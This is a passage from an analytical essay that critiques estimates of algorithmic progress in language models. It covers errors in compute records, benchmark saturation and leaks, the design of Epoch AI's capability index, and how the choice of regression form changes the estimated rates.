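| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | dropped | 5.7 months (1.7 to 28.0) | 4.3× (1.3× to 130×) |
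| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | assumed one epoch | 9.2 months (4.8 to 18.1) | 2.5× (1.6× to 5.7×) |

They concluded from the overlapping intervals that their result was robust to the choice, but the intervals overlap largely because they are so wide. Over five years, a halving time of 9.1 months gives about a 100-fold gain, while 3.5 months gives about a 145,000-fold gain.

The treatment of missing epoch counts matters more here than the definition. Assuming a single epoch is doubtful for older models. Ho and colleagues note that early models often trained only on the benchmark's own training text, and developers with so little text commonly went over it many times. If so, the assumption underestimates the compute used to train old models, which makes later progress look slower. The two rows that assume one epoch do show slower progress.

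The 3.5-month result is not trustworthy either. The fit behind it changes the definition of data and also drops 90 of the 231 models, so the difference cannot all be due to better epoch counts. The fitted coefficients are also strange. For tokens seen, they give −0.069/0.135 + 0.075/0.024 = −0.51 + 3.13, which would mean that each year researchers got about 40% worse at using parameters and 23 times better at using data. The regression seems to have separated the two trends poorly, so these rates probably don't describe what happened.

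### How random errors make progress look faster

Random errors in recorded compute flatten the estimated slope, which inflates the estimated rate of progress. For example, four hypothetical models might be released on the same day and trained with the same methods, but have compute records that are wrong by a factor of three, some too low and some too high.

| Model | True compute | Recorded compute | Performance |
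|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | low |
| B | 1 | 3 | low |
| C | 9 | 3 | high |
| D | 9 | 27 | high |

Going from low to high performance actually takes 9 times as much compute, but in the records the same improvement is spread over an 81-fold range, from A to D. That range is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, so a line fitted to the records has half the true slope.

In general,

estimated slope = true slope × V/(V + S)

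where V is the variance of true log compute among models of the same date and S is the variance of the error in log compute. Only models of the same date count towards V because the time trend absorbs the average growth of compute from year to year. In the example V and S are equal, which gives one half.

This example calculates the effect on the rate using the numbers from the simplified model of the standard regression, where true progress is 2.7× a year and compute grows 4× a year. It assumes that half the models at each date are small and half are large, and that every record is still wrong by a factor of three in a random direction.

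| Gap between small and large models of the same date | Estimated slope as a share of the true slope | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 50% | 30× |
| 100-fold | 81% | 4.7× |
| 10,000-fold | 95% | 3.1× |

Errors in compute estimates have little effect on results from a sample that mixes small academic models with huge commercial ones, but they severely distort results from a sample of frontier models that all used similar amounts of compute. The dataset of Ho and colleagues covers a wide range of compute, which should make it somewhat less sensitive to these errors. A regression on recent frontier models has little protection from them, and its compute figures are usually less accurate.

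Errors in compute records may have lowered the estimated effect of compute on capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its ordinary least-squares regression attributes 0.37 points of capability a year to the date and gives a rate of algorithmic progress of about 20× a year. Together, these imply a slope of 0.37/ln 20, or about 0.12 points of capability per unit of log compute. The average slope within Meta's Llama families, which have relatively well-documented compute, is 0.168. The difficulty of separating the effect of compute from that of the date could also produce a difference in this direction.

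Some errors leave the slope right on average. For example, staff might assume 40% utilization for every run while the true values vary between 30% and 50% in a way unrelated to the recorded figure. Errors that drift over time do not flatten the slope either, but they directly change the estimated rate of progress. If compute estimates for new models were accurate in 2023 but three times too high by 2026, recorded compute would grow 1.44 times too fast each year, and true progress of 2.7× a year would appear as only 1.9×. The standard regression has separate exponents for parameters and data, and an error in either quantity can distort both exponents, which makes the direction of the overall bias harder to predict.

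### Compute outside the record

Epoch AI defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but information on fine-tuning is scarce. The database names the base model for 709 fine-tuned models but has a fine-tuning compute figure for only 260. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts, is a larger problem. Developers of reasoning models rely on it heavily but, as Epoch AI notes, disclose little about how much compute it uses.

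This omission matters little when researchers measure a base model's loss on text, because they measure it before post-training. When they use benchmark scores, the omission makes progress look faster than it is. If a new model matches a two-year-old one with a ninth of the recorded compute, the estimated rate of progress is 3× a year. If its developer used the same amount of compute again for unrecorded reinforcement learning, the actual reduction is 4.5-fold, or 2.1× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the same concern about compute used to generate synthetic training data, and about the larger models that some developers use to teach smaller ones.

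Failed runs and preliminary experiments are also missing. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The usual definition of algorithmic progress allows the rest to be left out, but the resulting rate does not measure how fast AI development is getting cheaper. A company that uses 10 units of compute on experiments to save 5 on the final run has made algorithmic progress under this definition, even though it has used more compute overall.

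Dates introduce another error, because Epoch AI records when a model was published, announced or released, not when it was trained. If only the year is known, the database uses 1 July, which can be wrong by six months. A constant delay between training and release would shift every date equally and leave the estimated rate of progress unchanged, but the delay may not be constant, because training runs are getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they will last about nine months by around 2027.

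If the delay between settling a model's methods and releasing it grows over time, release dates make progress look slightly too slow. Suppose two models with equal scores came out three years apart and the newer one used 27 times less compute, which implies progress of 3× a year. If the older model's developer settled its methods three months before release, and the newer model's developer did so nine months before, the methods are only two and a half years apart and the rate is 3.7× a year. The dates matter far more over shorter periods. A fourfold reduction in compute between models released a year apart implies 4× a year, but the rate is 16× if the methods were six months apart and 2.5× if they were 18 months apart.

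## Records of performance in text prediction and on benchmarks

Performance records contain errors too. If testers randomly score some models a little too high and others a little too low, the intervals around the estimated slope and rate of progress get wider, but both estimates stay right on average, because performance is the quantity that the regression predicts. Random errors in compute, by contrast, flatten the estimated slope and inflate the estimated rate of progress.

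Errors that drift over the years bias the estimated rate of progress. In the simplified model of the standard regression, a time trend of 5% a year and a slope of 0.05 give true progress of 2.7× a year. If easier testing conditions lower the measured losses by another 1% a year, that drop adds to the time trend, and the estimated rate rises to e^(0.06/0.05), or 3.3× a year.

### Perplexity results from 226 papers

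Ho and colleagues collected perplexity results for about 410 language models from 226 papers. They tested 25 of the models themselves and relied on the developers' reported results for the rest. About 370 of the models had all four values required for the regression: perplexity, parameter count, dataset size and publication date.

The final sample has 231 models. Ho and colleagues left out models that they expected to scale differently, such as models that look up passages in an external store of text, compressed models, and small models trained to imitate larger ones. They also included at most three models per paper. The paper's main text and appendix do not quite agree on these two steps. According to the main text, the sample fell to 231 because of missing information, but according to the appendix, 370 models had enough information. The limit per paper removed about 50 models according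 to the main text and about 35 according to the appendix.

The bigger concern is whether the 231 results are comparable. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which is a fall of about 0.105 in the loss. Several differences in how developers trained and tested their models have effects at least as large:

| Difference | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent in measured progress |
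|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of word fragments instead of whole words | about 30% lower | 3.4 years |
| Undoing the benchmark's text preprocessing | about 10% lower | 1 year |
| Longer evaluation stride | up to about 10% higher | about 1 year, in the opposite direction |
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data | 8.27 to 5.59, or 32% lower | 3.7 years |
| Longer context | a few percent lower each year | 10–60% of each year's gain |

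Ho and colleagues took most of these figures from single experiments in other papers, so the figures show how large the effects can be, not their average size across the dataset. The 30%, for example, comes from an LSTM that predates GPT-2.

Vocabulary matters partly because perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 100 per word. If a different vocabulary splits the same text into 1.3 tokens per word, and the model assigns the text the same total probability, its perplexity per token is 100^(1/1.3), or about 35, even though the model has not improved. Researchers can convert one figure into the other only if they know which one a paper reports.

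Benchmark results depend partly on how the text is preprocessed and how the model is tested. WikiText-103 contains artefacts of how its makers split the text into words, such as detached punctuation, and GPT-2's developers improved their result by about 10% by reversing them. Some developers also let the model adapt to the test text as it reads, which sometimes has a similarly large effect.

Stride is how far a tester moves the model's reading window between passes over the test text. A longer stride saves computation, but the model then has to predict more tokens with little text before them. Ho and colleagues report that developers moved to longer strides as models grew, which systematically makes newer models look worse and progress look slower, yet they treat stride as a source of noise.

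The effect of Wikipedia is harder to judge. The earliest models usually trained on the benchmark's own training text, so they had seen plenty of similar articles. GPT-2 trained on a large collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia, which worsened its perplexity on WikiText. Later developers commonly included Wikipedia. In the experiment in the table, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data, without changing its size, improved the perplexity of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 8.27 to 5.59. That improvement is equivalent to 3.7 years of progress, or about 40 times as much compute at 2.7× a year. Some of it is a real gain from better data, but Wikipedia probably helps far more on a test made of Wikipedia articles than elsewhere.

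GPT-2 also gave the shortest halving time, 5.9 months, in Ho and colleagues' check on models with matching perplexities. This may be partly because GPT-2 scored unusually poorly for its compute, so later models trained on Wikipedia needed little compute to match it.

Longer context lowers perplexity because the model sees more of the text before each prediction. Ho and colleagues combined published relations between context length and loss with rough figures for the growth in context lengths. They concluded that longer contexts could reduce loss each year by 10–60% of the amount that algorithmic progress does. Their equation has no term for context length, so the time trend includes this gain. Removing it would lower their estimate of progress from 2.7× a year to between 2.4× and 1.5×. Better algorithms did much to make long contexts practical, so whether to remove the gain depends on what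 counts as progress.

### How much the inconsistencies could matter

Ho and colleagues reply that a 10% fall in perplexity every year is much more than changes in testing could plausibly produce. They also checked the effect of vocabulary size by adding a term for it to their preferred equation. The estimated halving time was 8.0 months (95% interval 4.0 to 17.1) with the term, compared with 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) without it. Both equations predicted left-out models equally well.

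The difference was small, probably because most developers used the usual vocabulary for each test, which was about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. The check gives good reason not to worry much about vocabulary, but it doesn't cover preprocessing, stride or training text. Ho and colleagues could not check the details of many evaluations because the papers left them out.

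Their reply convincingly answers the suggestion that the whole trend is an artefact, but it is weaker on the exact rate. If evaluation changes had lowered perplexity by 30% in total, spread evenly over the 11 years of data, they would account for about 3 percentage points of the 10% yearly fall. True progress would then be about 2.0× a year instead of 2.7×. That difference would matter to a forecast, although 2.0× is still well inside the published interval. Testing every model on the same text, as OpenAI's loss series does for its own models, would remove most of these differences in evaluation.

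### Saturation, leaks and test settings

Records of perplexity on WikiText cover a long period, but they measure a narrow skill. Benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%, are closer to what people use AI for. Their main drawback is that they soon saturate, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years.

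Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, changing slowly near the bottom and the top. On a typical curve, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 63% raises a score of 95% only to 97%, and a score of 99% only to 99.4%. Errors in the answer key leave even less room for improvement at the top, since a perfect model scores about 97% if 3% of the official answers are wrong. At the bottom, GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A researcher who uses one benchmark can therefore measure progress only over the short period when scores are in the middle.

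Benchmark scores can also be inflated by leaks, because questions and answers end up on the web and then in training data. A model that can solve 60% of a test's questions, and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of all the questions, would score 64%. Later models probably benefit more from leaks, because the benchmark has been public for longer. That would inflate the estimated rate of progress, which would hardly change if every model benefited equally.

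Developers can also raise a model's score without seeing the test questions, by training it on similar tasks. This training produces some real skill, so it is hard to decide how much of the gain to discount. A critic of Scher's estimate listed both leaks and test-directed training among the reasons to think it too high, but doubted that leaks were a big factor. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho says that training aimed at benchmarks should make readers only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

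The most direct numerical evidence on whether developers optimize for benchmarks comes from a test of the capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The paper classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Models seemed 0.12 points more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks. Random splits of the same benchmarks often produced similar gaps, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the paper found no significant evidence that developers had optimized for these tests.

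A difference of 0.12 is nonetheless large, because at the paper's slope of 0.168 it equals the effect of doubling the training compute. If optimization had inflated the whole index by that much over two years, the central estimate of 6× a year would fall to about 4×. The test is also weak where the problem is likely to be worst, because it leaves out all benchmarks from before 2024, which have had the longest time to leak, and because a developer can train for a benchmark without reporting the result.

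In its guide to the current version of the index, Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. These models often have the best-documented compute, and many of them set the record for the least compute used to reach a given score. If their scores are inflated, estimates of algorithmic progress based on the model that used the least compute at each score will be too high.

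The same model can get different scores under different test settings. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. Scher grouped models on this index by thresholds five points apart, so reasoning moves the model from the 40 threshold to the 45 threshold with no change in training compute. It missed the 50 threshold by 0.1 points. Scher used each model's highest reasoning setting. Older models had no such setting, so part of the measured reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given score comes from using more compute on each answer.

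Developers also choose which of their own scores to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that they may pick the best ones, and tries to limit the effect by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses Epoch AI's own results for five benchmarks and results from outside sources for the others. Those sources often used different prompts or supporting software for different models. When a model had several results under different settings, the paper uses the highest.

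### How the index joins benchmarks together

The index gets round saturation by using many benchmarks of different difficulty. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, a model with capability 2.5 scores σ(1), or 73%. A steep slope means that the benchmark goes from very hard to very easy over a narrow range of capability.

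Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 82% on the easy test and 38% on the hard one. Its capability is then 1.5 points above the difficulty of the easy test and 0.5 points below that of the hard test, so the hard test is 2 points more difficult. An old model that scores 50% on the easy test and a new model that scores 50% on the hard test therefore differ by 2 points in capability, even though they have no test in common.

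The team fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best predicted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model had about seven scores on average, and the scores covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The team left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. The team therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

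Epoch AI now publishes the index on a different scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By June 2026, the index used 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on the index can change for the same reason.

The choice of anchor does not affect the rate of algorithmic progress. Doubling the scale doubles both the yearly rise in capability at constant compute and the rise per unit of log compute, and the rate depends only on their ratio.

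### Rates of progress from the index

The paper derives several rates from the index. These are the main ones:

| Method | Rise per unit of log compute | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families, most capable models | 0.168 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Slope from Llama families, most efficient models | 0.168 | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
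| Slope from all models, most efficient models | 0.22 | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| Regression with a time trend | about 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct observation | not needed | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The first row is the paper's main estimate. Its range covers the 95% intervals from all three Llama families, and Ho's later survey gives the lower end as 2×. The "most efficient" models are those with the highest capability given their compute, and they are often not the most capable overall.

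The estimates in the two rows with a slope of 0.22 are probably too low. The team got that slope by plotting capability against compute for all models, ignoring their dates. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the gain from better methods, as the team points out. These rows have the narrowest intervals because the method uses many models, but the intervals don't account for this bias.

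For direct observation, the team divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 points wide. For each band they found the first model with a known compute figure, then the later models that set new records for low compute, and fitted a line if there were at least three. Ten bands gave these results:

| Capability band | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 400× |
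| 1.3 to 1.6 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 2× |

These amount to fewer than ten independent estimates because neighbouring bands share models. The two extreme results, for example, come from bands that overlap by two thirds. The bands are also wide. At 0.168 per unit of log compute, a difference of 0.3 points corresponds to a factor of 6 in compute, as much as a year of progress in the main estimate. The models that set records for low compute may well be among the weaker ones in their band, in which case the method exaggerates the saving. The team considers the method quite unreliable.

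Among models with about the same compute, capability rose by a median of 0.4 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6. With the Llama slope, 0.4 points a year is equivalent to about 11× a year, close to the 10× from the bands.

Scher used nearly the same method with scores from Artificial Analysis and found a median of 16× a year. Results for single levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher considered more reliable was 57×. Part of the difference between 16× and 10× could come from the Artificial Analysis index, which is a plain average of ten benchmarks and includes recent ones for tasks such as using software tools. Hardly any developer trained for those tasks two years earlier, so old models look weak on them and progress looks faster. Artificial Analysis also lists some scores for older models as estimates without explaining how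 it made them. When Scher used only models released since July 2024, which mostly have measured scores, the results were similar, with a median of about 17× and a weighted average of about 71×.

Scher also disputes the paper's choice of main method, because the crucial slope comes from only 12 Llama models, while direct observation uses more models. This is a fair criticism of the 6× estimate, but it does not make the direct results more reliable, because they vary so much from one band to the next.

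### No natural unit of capability

A deeper objection applies to every estimate that uses distances on a capability scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. A person with an IQ of 130 does better on tests than a person with 115, but the test results don't show that the gap between them equals the gap between 85 and 100. The equal intervals come from the test makers' assumptions. By the same argument, benchmark scores can rank AI models by capability but can't measure the gaps between them.

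The index's intervals depend on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. The team also fitted an alternative in which the score rises in a straight line between 0 and 100%, which makes the first rise about three times as large as the second. Both versions fitted the scores almost equally well, with R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line, so there is little reason in the data to prefer one set of intervals to the other.

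Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This is better read as a description of how the model works than as something Epoch AI has measured. Time horizons also involve a choice of scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for acceleration using the logarithm of the time horizon, to make the growth roughly linear.

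The intervals matter for estimates of algorithmic progress because the main method measures the effect of compute on one part of the scale and applies it to another. The slope of 0.168 comes from Llama models, while the yearly gain comes from the most capable models at each date. The frontier rises by about 0.55 points a year, of which growth in compute accounts for about 0.25 and algorithmic progress for about 0.30, which gives a rate of 6× a year. If the index stretched distances at the frontier by a quarter compared with distances among the Llama models, the real rise would be 0.44 points, leaving 0.19 for algorithmic progress and a rate of 3×. If the real rise were 0.66 points, the rate would be 11×.

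An uneven scale might also explain the unusually low slope of the Llama 3.1 family. Its models are more capable than the earlier Llama models, and the index may compress differences at that level. Four models per family are too few to reliably distinguish this compression from a real fall in the effect of compute.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. Benchmark makers design new tests to separate the current models, so the index partly reflects what they expect those models to be good at. The team thinks their set is probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, where developers have also focused. Because the index gives each model a single number, it doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several do worse on GeoBench, which involves images.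 Each model has about seven scores, so its estimated capability can depend on which tests someone happened to run.

The index still predicts individual benchmark scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 results. When the team repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the frontier's yearly rise had a median of 0.54 points and stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. These results suggest that there is a general tendency to score well and that the index captures it, but they do not test whether the intervals are right.

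The index also correlates with METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks. The team fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. However, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two measures may share the same distortions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

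Measuring algorithmic progress, though, does not require the index to have a natural unit of capability. Two models that are equally capable on one scale are equally capable on any other scale that preserves the order, so the objection does not affect comparisons at matched capability if the bands are narrow enough. The regressions would work if capability rose linearly with log compute whenever the training recipe stayed the same. Each one-point increase on the index would then correspond to multiplying compute by a fixed factor, which researchers could test by training models across a wide range of sizes with the same recipe.

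## How the functional form and the time trend change the answer

Two researchers can estimate different rates of algorithmic progress from the same data if they choose different equations. Each has to assume how loss depends on scale and whether methods improve at a steady rate.

### Fifteen structures and about 90 fits

The roughly 90 specifications that Ho and colleagues compared come from only 15 structures, each fitted with several strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. The structures differ in whether better methods increase the effective number of parameters, the effective amount of data or both; in which terms vary between tests; and in whether the scaling exponents change over time.

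The estimated rate of progress depends on whether progress enters the equation through the data term or the parameter term, because their exponents differ. In the first version's preferred fit, the data term has a time coefficient of 0.036 and an exponent of 0.040, which gives 0.90 log units a year, or 2.5×. If the same yearly fall belonged to the parameter term, whose exponent is 0.068, the rate would be 0.53 log units a year, or 1.7×. This is only an illustration, since a real refit would also change the exponents, but it shows how two equations can give the same yearly fall in loss and still convert it into different amounts of compute.

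The estimate also depends on which terms can differ between tests. The preferred equation gives each test its own constants but the same exponents. A version that also gives each test its own exponents predicted left-out models very slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.0485 against 0.0486. Ho and colleagues chose the simpler equation because it has two fewer parameters and gives a single rate of progress. With separate exponents, each test has its own rate. For instance, if the time coefficient were 0.036 on every test, an exponent of 0.03 on one would give 3.3× a year, and an exponent of 0.05 on another would give 2.1×. The choice was reasonable, but the single rate follows from it and isn't evidence that progress was equally fast on every test.

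Three other model structures use different kinds of scaling exponents, and in two of them the exponents change over time. Exponents could plausibly change, because architectures scale differently and Hoffmann and colleagues changed the scaling law when they found a better way to divide compute between parameters and data. In the standard equation, a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every training run size. If the exponent rises over time, larger runs save a greater proportion than smaller ones.

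In a simplified version with only total compute C, loss is proportional to C^(−β), and β rises by b each year. The compute needed for a fixed loss then falls by b × ln C/β natural log units a year. With β = 0.05 and b = 0.001, the rate is 2.3× a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2.7× at 5 × 10²¹ and 3.2× at 10²⁵. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' data, most of which lie below 10²² FLOP, a rising β would be hard to distinguish from a steady rate of 2.7×. Forecasters mainly need the rate at the highest compute levels, where the two assumptions give different answers. Ho and colleagues found that structures with more flexible exponents predicted left-out models nearly as well as their preferred structure, with R² typically between 0.88 and 0.91.

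The method of converting coefficients into a rate matters much less. As a check, Ho and colleagues calculated how much loss would fall if compute doubled and was split optimally between parameters and data, and then how long better methods would take to produce the same fall. They got 8.6 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.5, almost the same as the 8.4 months from the formula.

### Why predictive accuracy does not settle the rate

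Ho and colleagues ranked their specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well each one predicts the loss of a model left out of the fit. This method is good at catching equations that are too flexible, because they fit noise in the remaining models and predict the missing one badly, but it is much worse at finding the right rate of progress.

Two equations can imply substantially different rates of progress and still be hard to tell apart by fit, partly because the difference between their predictions is small compared with the errors. A mean squared error of 0.0486 means that a typical prediction misses the loss by about 0.22. A year of algorithmic progress lowers the loss by about 0.105, so the typical error equals about two years of progress.

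The missing model also usually comes from the same years as the remaining models and has a similar size for its date, so any equation that follows the general trend will predict its loss well. Equations that split the trend differently between compute and methods give different predictions only for unusual models, such as an old design with a great deal of compute or a new one with very little. In the simplified model of the standard regression, slopes of 0.035 and 0.050 gave apparent progress of 7.6× and 2.7× a year. Both slopes predict the same loss for a model with the usual compute for its date. For a model with a hundredth of that compute, their predictions differ by 0.015 × ln 100, or about 7%. At a loss of 3 this is 0.21, which is no larger than the typical error, so a researcher would need many such models to choose between the slopes.

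Pooling the ten best fits is sensible when no single equation is clearly right, and it gave an estimate of 7.8 months with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. This interval includes some of the uncertainty about which equation to use, which the interval from a single fit leaves out. But it covers only the structures that Ho and colleagues tried, and ranking those by predictive accuracy does not remove an error they all share.

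### Why the loss floor hardly moved the regression

Ho and colleagues mostly left out the loss floor, which amounts to assuming that a good enough model could predict Wikipedia perfectly. That assumption is certainly false, but adding a floor barely moved their central estimate. It did widen the interval around the 8.8 months, to 4.2–18.7 months, or 7.2× to 1.6× a year.

The algebra explains why. With total compute C, date Y and a floor E, the simplified equation is

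L = E + K × C^(−β) × e^(−τY)

One more unit of log compute lowers the loss L by about β × (L − E), and one more year lowers it by about τ × (L − E). The rate of progress is the second effect divided by the first, so L − E cancels and leaves τ/β. If a researcher sets the floor E too low, L − E is too large and the fitted β and τ are both too small, but these errors mostly cancel in the ratio.

They cancel only if both coefficients come from the same data, so they don't cancel when someone takes a fall in loss from one source and an exponent from another. Anyone trying to interpret OpenAI's recent loss figures has this problem.

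### A steady trend, a break or separate trends

The standard equation also assumes that methods improve at a constant exponential rate. Ho and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. They added a dummy variable that is 0 for models published before that date and 1 for later models, which gives a separate halving time for each period. They repeated the test for each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020.

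Progress was faster after each of the five cutoff years tested, but the difference was marked only for 2017. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence for a sudden acceleration, and added that their method could easily miss a smaller one. The 2017 result is somewhat suspect because the data before that year are sparse, so a few early models largely determine the earlier rate. Testing five cutoffs also makes it more likely that one will show a large difference by chance. A 2018 cutoff shows no comparable difference, even though it also separates the periods before and after the transformer's arrival in 2017 and includes more early data.

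Later work looks for changes in how fast capability scores rise. In an April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The measures were Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model must write working code.

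Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the earliest models, predicting all the later ones, then adding one more observation and repeating the process. The main criterion was the average error over the next six months. This test is stricter than leaving out one model at a time and closer to what a forecaster does, since it never uses later models to predict earlier ones.

For three of the four measures, an accelerating trend fitted the data from 2023 onward better than a single straight line. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted these three best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models,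 so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress sped up but could not determine by how much, because several accelerating curves predicted about equally well on any one measure. The three measures that showed acceleration also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The term "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including longer reasoning before each answer and more compute for reinforcement learning, and the two-line fit cannot separate their effects.

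A single trend for the whole industry can also hide when each company changed pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer points out that the frontier of Epoch AI's index roughly doubled its pace in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models did. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, at a different date, and the leading company at the time set the frontier's trend, so there was no second industry-wide speed-up.

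The dispute matters because people explain the two changes differently. METR studied AI's contribution to research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range about 1.3× to 3×) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, the faster pace comes from a change that OpenAI has already gone through, and there is less reason to expect further acceleration from it.

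The shape of Anthropic's break is also uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, one can argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Unreleased models rule out that reading, and including them gives a pace about 1.9 times as fast as before. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast also fit the data well. The three readings give fairly similar values for the recent past, but the future gains they imply differ by almost a factor of two. If the old pace had been 15 points a year, two more years would add 30 points after a pure jump, 49 points at 1.63 times the old pace, and 57 points at 1.9 times.

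### Faster capability growth is not the same as faster algorithmic progress

None of these tests measures algorithmic progress directly. Capability can accelerate because compute or algorithmic efficiency grew faster, or because each unit of effective compute started to yield more capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 6× a year, based on a rise in frontier capability of 0.55 points a year, a slope of 0.168 and growth in actual compute of about 1.49 log units a year. Suppose capability growth doubles to 1.10 points a year while actual compute keeps growing at the same rate. If the slope is still 0.168, efficiency must be growing by 5.06 log units a year, or about 160×. If the slope has also doubled, efficiency is still growing 6× a year, so algorithmic progress has not accelerated.

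Reinforcement learning could realistically change the slope. It can make the same pre-trained model much more capable, and if developers apply more of it to larger models, capability will rise faster with pre-training compute. It also uses compute, most of which is missing from public records. A regression that uses only the date, the recorded compute and the score will count the whole gain in capability as the result of better algorithms.

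OpenAI's own models provide a clean example. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared their pre-training losses with their scores on the version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic uses internally. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
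| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability index rose by 22 points, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. The loss fell by only 0.002, which is worth about 5% more effective compute, assuming an exponent of 0.05 and no floor on the loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored clearly lower on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

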